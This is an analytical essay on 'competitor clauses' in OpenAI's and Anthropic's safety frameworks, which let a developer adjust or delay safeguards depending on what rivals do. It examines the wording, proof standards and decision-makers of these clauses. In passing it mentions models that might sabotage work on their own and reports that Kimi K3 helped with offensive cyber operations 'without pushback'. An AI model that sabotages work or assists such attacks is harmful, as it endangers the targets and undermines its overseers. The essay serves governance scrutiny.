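# Competitor exceptions in AI developers' safety frameworks and who should decide when they apply

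## What competitor clauses are and why developers write them

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy for managing the most dangerous abilities of its AI models. It wrote in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability then available) releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's conditions for doing so include first confirming that the risk has really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

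A competitor clause is a provision that makes a developer's safety duties depend on what rival developers do. Some clauses relax a duty when rivals are less careful. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), some duties to delay apply only when rivals are behind or are being careful themselves. The reasoning behind both versions is that one firm's caution improves safety less when other firms aren't cautious. That may well be true. But the firm that relies on the clause also gains from it, so anyone who writes, invokes or judges one has to consider whether that firm should decide if the condition is met.

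### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the protections it will apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have followed. The basic commitment is an if-then promise, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it released the third version of its policy. If a model passes a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must apply stricter safeguards. These include filters against misuse, monitoring, and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere.

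Biological weapons are the standard example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the framework's High threshold for biology when it can give a novice with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 could. To test for this, OpenAI takes a version of the model that almost never refuses and asks it questions ranging from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that advises company leadership on whether safeguards are sufficient.

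If the SAG concludes that the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI must tighten security for the model and, before outsiders can use it, put safeguards against misuse in place. These could include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and withstand attempts to trick it, detecting abuse and stopping it in time, or restricting access to people OpenAI trusts. The SAG assesses whether the remaining risk is small enough and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The next threshold is Critical, which in biology covers, for example, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

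Companies adopted these commitments voluntarily, and many remain voluntary. Anthropic still calls its policy a "voluntary framework", but it lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice as measures that now start to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI address those requirements largely through separate documents. When OpenAI introduced its compliance document, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic says its policy may also serve some regulatory purposes. Still, the competitor clauses are in documents that the companies wrote for themselves and can rewrite.

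Developers do revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. OpenAI's competitor clause dates from version 2 of its framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was reworking the whole document. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was also working on a framework to codify a newer practice, writing a structured argument that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI could keep, change or remove the competitor clause as it makes these revisions.

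### Three ways to count the risk

Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and the model's filters hardly work. OpenAI has a model of similar ability behind strong filters. What has the rival's release changed?

The rival's conduct has raised the baseline risk, which is the risk already present from other developers' systems. It may also have lowered the marginal risk of OpenAI's model, which is the risk the model adds to that baseline. A would-be attacker whom OpenAI turns away can now go to the rival, so OpenAI's filters prevent less harm than they did the week before. OpenAI itself writes that a rival's conduct could limit how far its own safeguards reduce risk. The absolute risk of OpenAI's model, which is the chance of severe harm from OpenAI's own systems whatever others do, has not changed.

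A developer can therefore correctly describe the same system as very dangerous and as adding little danger. Anthropic has promised that its periodic Risk Reports, which are published assessments of its models' risks and its reasons for going ahead, will acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is limited. Deciding how small a marginal risk must be to justify going ahead is harder, and is partly a quantitative question.

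Even without a declared exception, OpenAI's SAG considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, among other factors, when it assesses safeguards for a new release.

### Relaxation clauses and conditional commitments

OpenAI's provision is a relaxation clause, meaning that the duty normally applies but the company may lower it because of what a rival has done. Anthropic's policy used to work this way too. Williams and Freund point to an "escape clause" in a footnote of the earlier versions that would have allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards.

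The third version, of February 2026, replaced this with conditional commitments, which apply only if competitors are behind or are also being careful. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay as long as it needs to, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

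According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with a high level of safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower it, while the new one starts lower and requires Anthropic to raise it in certain circumstances. But Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do, and says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases that the commitments do not cover.

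Relaxation clauses and conditional commitments can have opposite results under nearly the same conditions when nobody knows what the rival is doing, which is probably most of the time. Under a relaxation clause, the duty stays in force because the developer has to confirm the rival's conduct before it may lower anything, whereas under a conditional commitment, the duty doesn't apply until there is clear or strong evidence.

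### The collective-action argument

Anthropic gives the fullest statement of why a developer's duties should depend on other developers at all. It presents the matter as a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each loses by holding back alone. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on every developer's systems, so one firm's safeguards control only a part of it.
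2. If a careful firm stops to build better safeguards and its rivals do not, the rivals carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The careful firm falls behind and loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence how the technology develops.
4. The world could then be less safe than if the firm had kept going with imperfect safeguards.
5. So the firm should not promise to stop regardless of what others do.

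The first step is hard to dispute. The later steps are claims about how the industry behaves, and there is little evidence for them. In July 2026, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but said it looked likely enough to prepare for.

Events in autumn 2026 partly tested the claim that a firm which stops alone loses its place. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and said in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. It has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At the end of November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January.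 The Associated Press story carried by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives the delay as at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the market punishes caution, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and a share price is a poor guide to who will have the best model next year. The episodes do show that leading developers can stop on their own for a few weeks, and that they sometimes choose to. The argument is mainly about longer stops, which nobody has tried.

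The argument depends mostly on another premise, that having the careful firm at the frontier lowers total risk. Amodei (2026) says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that builds AI carefully can reduce the overall risk below what it would be if the company did not exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy published safety techniques, and copy responsible practices too once they notice that job candidates and customers care about them. Some evidence supports this. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later introduced filters against biological misuse resembling Anthropic's. But most of this account comes from Anthropic itself, nobody knows what those companies would have done otherwise, and the spread of similar policies does not show that the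 chance of catastrophe has fallen.

However, Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". WPXI reported that the nonprofit METR, which Anthropic invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a careful firm makes everyone faster, everyone has less time for safety work, and the firm's good example has to outweigh that loss. No published evidence comes close to settling whether it does.

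Amodei also notes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This matters because the collective-action argument holds only if a company's influence falls sharply as it drops back. If influence fades gradually, a pause of some months would reduce the company's influence only a little and may be well worth it.

The argument that a firm should stay at the frontier to influence other developers also conflicts with marginal risk analysis, which Anthropic defines as weighing its own risks in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the firm can change what other developers do, some of those risks are avoidable. A firm whose good practices lead rivals to improve could presumably also lead them to relax by relaxing its own standards, and an honest estimate of its marginal risk would have to include that effect.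 Williams and Freund have a similar worry, that other companies will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also suggest that stopping might gain a firm influence, since a real pause would be a credible signal that the danger is serious. On the whole, though, they accept that the collective action problem is real.

Developers also have more practical reasons. Some safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise such security, but not obviously a reason to make the promise depend on what competitors do. An absolute promise to pause at a threshold also gives a company a motive to find that it has not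 reached it. Williams and Freund think it better for a developer to be open about its limits than to leave in place a promise it will not honour.

### The firm that gains is the firm that judges

Even if the whole argument is correct, it shows only that a developer's duties should depend on its rivals' conduct, not that the developer should be the one to assess that conduct.

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves when their competitor clauses apply. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, normally decide. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of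 trustees with powers over board appointments and some safety decisions. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's clause provides, but it is still part of the company's own governance.

The firm also knows more about its own models than about its competitors'. It has test results and internal debates that outsiders mostly do not see, but the trigger concerns another developer's models. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether its scenarios apply and will have to use its best judgment. OpenAI says that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Under that uncertainty, a firm's commercial interest favors using the exception. Williams and Freund expected that, had Anthropic kept its old escape clause and used it, the company would have had an incentive to argue that the added risk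 was small "even when it wasn't".

None of this requires bad faith. People who believe that their company is the careful one will find it easy to believe that a rival is reckless, and people at the rival may think the same about them. There is also no existing neutral body to make the decision. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist even for external review of its Risk Reports, and a reviewer of competitor claims would need confidential information from at least two companies that have strong reasons to keep secrets from each other.

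## What the clauses permit, line by line

When a developer decides for itself whether a competitor exception applies, the wording of the exception is its main constraint. How much a clause permits depends on six things: what triggers it, what proof the developer needs, what the developer may relax, what minimum requirements remain, what must be disclosed, and who decides. OpenAI and Anthropic specify some of these in detail and leave others open, and much of what their clauses permit depends on single words.

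### OpenAI's exception in section 4.3

OpenAI set out its exception in one paragraph of the Preparedness Framework, with three conditions attached. The exception can apply only if its trigger is met, meaning that another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. The system must fall within one of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. The change log refers to a system "we would assess" as High or Critical, so OpenAI applies its own thresholds regardless of the rival's own assessment.

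The word "develop" makes the trigger much broader. In its announcement the same day, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, and the change log also mentions only release. Anyone with an account can use a released biology model with weak filters, but an unreleased one is available only to the rival's staff and anyone who steals it, so it changes a would-be attacker's options much less.

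OpenAI does not require filters against misuse on a High biology model until outsiders can use it. A rival that has built such a model but not yet added filters may be at the stage OpenAI was at a few months earlier. A sensible reader would therefore take "develop" to refer to the protections OpenAI requires before release. These include security against theft for all High models, safeguards against a cyber model acting harmfully on its own when staff use it internally on a large scale, and safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model. But OpenAI did not write that limit into the clause, so an executive could cite its wording to invoke it over a rival's unreleased model.

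On proof, OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". The words "has occurred" rule out acting on a forecast that a rival will soon release something. "Such a scenario" could mean only the rival's conduct, or it could also include the consequence OpenAI mentions in the previous sentence, a significant increase in baseline risk. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed", which fits the more demanding reading. So the announcement is stricter than the framework both on what the rival must have done and on what OpenAI must confirm. The framework presumably takes precedence. OpenAI doesn't define rigorous confirmation in either document.

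If the trigger holds, OpenAI may adjust "the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". A rival's poorly safeguarded cyber model therefore does not justify weakening OpenAI's biology filters. Within an area, OpenAI did not tie the adjustment to the level that the rival reached, so this wording alone could allow OpenAI to lower safeguards on a Critical model in response to a rival's unprotected High model. That would be hard to defend under the condition on overall risk, because OpenAI defines Critical capability by a qualitatively new route to severe harm, which a High model does not provide.

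It is also unclear whether "safeguards" includes security for the model's weights. OpenAI lists security controls and safeguards separately in its table of thresholds, but uses "safeguards" for both in section 4.4, directly after the exception. If the wider sense applies, OpenAI could cite a rival's poor filters as grounds for weakening its own protection against theft. That would be odd, since someone who steals the weights can probably remove the filters too.

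The text also permits OpenAI to end the halt on developing Critical models earlier, though the drafters may well not have intended this. Section 4.3 does not mention the halt, but the halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI can lower the standard for what is adequate, it can meet that condition sooner.

The clause has no end date either. If the rival repairs its filters a month later, OpenAI has no explicit duty to restore its own. It would have to raise them only enough to keep them stronger than the rival's.

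Even after invoking the clause, OpenAI promises to remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom. This sets a minimum for its safeguards, but the minimum falls if the rival's safeguards weaken. If the rival has no filters, a filter that stops only the laziest attempts is already more protective. Two careful firms with identical clauses could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other for long, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third firm with no safeguards would allow both to weaken theirs.

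The remaining protection is that lower safeguards must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is the clause's main limit, and the only one that does not depend on the rival's safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase.

OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment, but it does not promise to name the rival, describe what it has lowered, or publish its assessment of overall risk. It must also share information to support its claim to be more protective than the rival, but the word "publicly" is missing there, so a private briefing might be enough. OpenAI's announcement said it would "first" take these steps, which suggests that the acknowledgement comes before the change, but the framework omits that word. Some detail could still become public, because OpenAI publishes its reasoning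 for major deployments and describes the safeguards on models above the High threshold, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise both.

Section 4.3 identifies the decision-maker only as "we", so the decision falls, as usual, to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate. The board can reverse it.

### The quieter route in section 4.2

OpenAI can also take a rival's conduct into account without invoking section 4.3. Section 4.2 covers the ordinary question of whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The SAG bases its answer on how capable the model is, what harm it could cause, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. To assess that baseline, it reviews outside models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of how their developers protect them.

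For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses how to measure its effectiveness and what threshold it should reach. Suppose a biology filter should stop 99% of serious attempts, but the filter on a new model stops 95%. Suppose a rival then releases a comparable model with hardly any filters.

Under section 4.3, OpenAI could lower the requirement to 95% after confirming what the rival did, assessing the overall risk and publicly acknowledging the change. Under section 4.2, the SAG could keep the requirement as it is and conclude that 95% is sufficient for this release because attackers can use other models. The public gets the same model either way, but under section 4.2 OpenAI does not have to confirm anything rigorously, stay above the rival, or tell anyone that the decision depended on the rival.

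Sections 4.2 and 4.3 are probably more naturally read as separate routes to reducing safeguards, because section 4.2 does not refer to the conditions in section 4.3 or say how much weight the SAG should give the baseline. OpenAI could reply that section 4.3 governs every reduction and that section 4.2 only requires the SAG to know what else is on the market. The text allows that reading, and considering the baseline can also lead to stricter safeguards. If every other developer protects its models well, a gap at OpenAI offers attackers something they cannot get elsewhere.

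Section 4.2 is narrower than section 4.3 in one respect, because it counts only models that other companies have deployed. But the reliance on public evidence could make rivals' safeguards look weaker than they are. A company that protects its model well might publish little about how it does so, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. The baseline would then look higher than it is, and OpenAI's own safeguards would look more adequate.

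A rival's release has less effect on whether a model counts as High. For biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, and for self-improvement it compares the model's impact with its researchers' productivity in 2024, so a competitor's release changes neither baseline. The cyber threshold has no baseline date. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations, and a developer could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once a rival's model has removed it. OpenAI's general rule for choosing which risks to track uses a world without frontier AI as its baseline, which counts against that argument, but a date in the threshold itself would settle the question.

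### Whether the clause is still in force

According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November 2026, and its *Path to Astra* (1 September) still applied the old one and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The version with section 4.3 therefore seems to remain in force, though anyone relying on the clause should first check whether OpenAI has replaced it.

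*Path to Astra* also shows that the softer statements in these documents may not hold. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. In September 2026 it declared that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, apparently with the same version still in place. Section 4.3 covers Critical systems as well as High ones, so OpenAI now has a model to which the broadest part of its exception could apply. That does not mean OpenAI has used the exception, and it said it required stronger safeguards for Astra.

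OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it wrote for California and the European Union, has no competitor exception. Under the framework, if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have brought the risk down. The framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage.

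If OpenAI invoked section 4.3, its promises in the compliance document would therefore still apply, and they could serve as a second minimum standard. That standard would not be very strong, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. Its risk assessments may also draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models", which is another way for a rival's conduct to affect its decisions. But OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. If the reasoning depended on a rival's weak safeguards, the record should show it.

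### Anthropic's exceptions before 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence.

The exception to that duty was for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it created an imminent global catastrophe that AI would help prevent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would present its reasons publicly as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with poor filters would not have come close to meeting this test.

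Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

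This is the escape clause that Williams and Freund discuss, and it was looser than OpenAI's in several ways. Anthropic could act on what a rival was about to do, whereas OpenAI has to confirm what has already happened. Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the rival. It also assumed that its added risk would be small, while OpenAI has to assess whether overall risk would rise. But Anthropic promised to lobby for regulation, which OpenAI does not, and to acknowledge the overall level of risk, which goes further than OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment.

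The changelog in Anthropic's current policy has entries for every version since 2023 but mentions neither the emergency exception nor the footnote, so readers have to compare the versions to find out when a competitor clause was added or removed. In the October 2024 entry, Anthropic describes the policy as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was true of the main text, but the footnote qualified that commitment. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and links to an explanation elsewhere.

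### The three scenarios in Anthropic's Appendix A

Version 3 replaced the footnote with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, has three scenarios. Two of them can oblige Anthropic to delay, but both apply only to a model that meets the definition of "highly capable".

One way to meet the threshold is a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times their cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise have expected, and also double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. Automation must plausibly have caused a large part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold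 in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the current version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. That may well be a reasonable way to identify runaway acceleration, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define. But the revised definition also affects when the competitor commitments can apply, although Anthropic did not change their wording.

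The definition may already matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a wide range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the dramatic acceleration threshold already looked crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

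Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. This is thin evidence, since the article is an AI-written Swedish summary based on the headline and introduction of a Financial Times article. It also does not establish that a competitor commitment applies, because crossing the threshold has other consequences, such as mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, and both delay scenarios also depend on facts about Anthropic's rivals.

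Under the scenario "Anthropic in the lead", the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends if Anthropic merely changes its belief about its lead. Amodei has said that leading American developers are usually a few months apart, so such evidence would be rare, and a single report of a rival's progress might be enough to end the delay.

In the scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures", Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding its competitors' protections. The scenario requires strong evidence of such measures at every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, so one reckless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this commitment. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have to match the best of its competitors or only their general level.

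These scenarios leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two other companies have highly capable models, and one of the others cannot show that its model is safe. Anthropic is not in the lead and not all its competitors are careful, so neither scenario requires it to delay. Anthropic has said since April 2026 that it might pause anyway. But the appendix leaves the choice to Anthropic in the situation that seems most likely, a close race with at least one competitor whose safety is in doubt.

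The third scenario, "General upleveling", does not depend on a highly capable model, so it can apply at any time. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime. The cost condition could excuse Anthropic from some of the most useful improvements, such as a security measure that is cheap only for a company with its own data centres.

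Anthropic doesn't commit to announcing its decision that a scenario does or doesn't apply. It also doesn't name a separate decision-maker for the appendix, so by default the decision falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and to the chief executive.

### What holds whatever rivals do

Anthropic's commitments start low and rise, so the floor is in a different part of its policy, the column of measures it plans to take as a company. How firm the floor is depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain filters at least as robust as its first generation, along with access controls, red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to break the protections) and security measures. For novel weapons, it will apply protections at least that strong to a wider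 set of uses.

For models that might sabotage work on their own initiative, Anthropic mainly plans to describe their behaviour, monitoring and level of risk in Risk Reports. Where AI could automate research, Anthropic promises specific projects, such as comprehensive logging of its AI development, but says it cannot guarantee safety alone. The table has no row for cyberattacks, one of the three areas OpenAI's exception covers. So Anthropic has a minimum standard of protection against biological misuse that applies whatever its rivals do, which OpenAI's clause lacks. In other areas, Anthropic mostly commits to reporting and research.

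Anthropic can weaken safeguards outside that floor without reference to competitors. When it describes a protection in a Risk Report, it commits to either maintaining that protection or reporting the deviation, usually in a later report. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

### When a Risk Report relies on marginal risk

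Anthropic can still use a competitor's conduct as a reason to go ahead, but it must explain that reasoning publicly. The extra requirements apply when Anthropic both determines that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution to that risk is small.

Anthropic must then explain in the Risk Report what it knows about how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, now and in the future, and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out any benefits of keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier, including benefits for safety research and policy. It must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement resembles the old footnote's promise to lobby the government, except that Anthropic must now report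 on its efforts.

These requirements begin when marginal risk is "partly" the justification. The stricter approval rule, which brings in the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, begins only when marginal risk plays "a major role". A decision could therefore discuss competitors at length and still need only the executives' approval. Both rules apply only if Anthropic first concludes that industry-wide risk is high. If it called the risk moderate, it could mention competitors in passing without having to provide any of the extra material.

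Still, readers of Anthropic's report would learn much more than section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework requires OpenAI to disclose. Whatever Anthropic says about competitors, it must state the absolute risk that remains for each kind of threat, not only the smaller marginal risk. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive details from the public version, but it must disclose that it has done so, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. However, Anthropic does not commit to the substantive conditions of OpenAI's exception. It has no duty to confirm its picture of competitors rigorously, to stay more protective than they are, or to show that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

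### Comparisons with rivals at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind used more general language in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they benefit society much less unless every relevant developer applies them. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's exception, which is limited to one capability area at a time, and Google DeepMind set no standard of proof for it.

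Meta's framework of the same month used the comparison at an earlier stage, when Meta was deciding whether a model was dangerous enough to need special treatment. Meta asked whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released something equally capable, Meta could perhaps have argued that its own model enabled nothing unique. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track, but OpenAI's comparison is with a world without frontier AI, which rules out that argument.

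### The OpenAI and Anthropic provisions compared

| Question | OpenAI, section 4.3 | OpenAI, section 4.2 | Anthropic, delay scenarios in Appendix A | Anthropic, marginal risk in a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Other companies have deployed models above OpenAI's thresholds | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and either leads clearly or has only careful competitors | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution |
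| What proof does the developer need? | Rigorous confirmation, undefined | A review of deployments and any public evidence of safeguards | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all competitors are careful | An account of what Anthropic knows; no set standard |
| What changes? | The required level of safeguards in that capability area | The judgment of whether existing safeguards are sufficient | A duty to delay begins; without the evidence, it does not apply | The case for going ahead despite high absolute risk |
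| What floor remains? | More protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | None specific to rivals; safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" risk | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse |
| What must it disclose? | The fact of the adjustment, and information supporting its claim to be more protective | Nothing specific to rivals | Nothing specific to the scenario | The comparison with competitors, its role in the decision, the benefits and the advocacy |
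| Who decides? | Company leadership, advised by the SAG; the board can reverse | The SAG assesses and leadership decides | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, by default | The same two; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |

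## Confirming what a rival has done

OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done, and Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence. Neither company says how much evidence is enough, so whoever applies these clauses has to decide. They also have to establish whether the rival's model has the dangerous ability, whether its safeguards are weaker, and whether outsiders can use it yet.

It is usually easy to find out whether outsiders can use a model, because companies advertise the models they sell access to. But companies often release the same model in several forms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered Grok 4 both in a consumer app and through an API, the interface that lets other companies build products on a model. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), part of the model's caution came from a refusal policy in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a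 conversation. API customers could supply their own system prompts but app users could not, so testing the app did not show how safe the model was when used through the API.

### Does the model have the dangerous ability?

The natural starting point is the rival's own test results, which most leading developers publish in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model (xAI calls it a model card). xAI reported that Grok 4, through the API, scored 47% on a test of spotting problems in biological lab protocols, while human experts scored 38%. On the text questions of a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the app, while experts scored 22%.

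An admission like this is somewhat credible because it invites criticism of the company that makes it, but it is also a kind of advertising. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that Musk called Grok 4 "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything" at the launch and a minute later said it was better than that.

Test scores also don't translate directly into OpenAI's thresholds. The High threshold in biology is about whether a model helps novices, and a model can outscore virologists on written questions without being much help to a beginner in a lab. xAI cautions that a high score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

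OpenAI could run its own tests on a rival's model, but its method calls for a version that almost never refuses, which a rival is unlikely to provide. A model that refuses half the questions will look less able than it is. OpenAI's framework already treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence of a dangerous ability, while a low score shows very little. Tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly avoid this problem because testers can remove the refusals themselves.

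Government evaluators are better placed than competitors to confirm what a rival has done, because they have less to gain from the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about three weeks after its release in June 2026. CAISI (2026) judged the model similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about four months old, in cyber capabilities. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is particularly useful to OpenAI because it knows how it classified that model.

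An official evaluation can still leave the main question unanswered. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). That ranking is weak evidence of how well the model can attack computers. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this directly. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) dates their preliminary assessment to 23 July, only a week after the release.

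Their main test was ExploitBench, which, as CAISI explains, gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But on 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability relied on ExploitBench alone and had a wide margin of error.

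Reasonable people could disagree about whether that makes Kimi K3 a High model, even with the full results. One way to reach OpenAI's cyber threshold is to automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but ExploitBench does not test discovery. The other is to automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets". Kimi K3 did complete a simulated network attack, so the answer may depend on how well defended the simulated network was.

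### Are its safeguards weaker?

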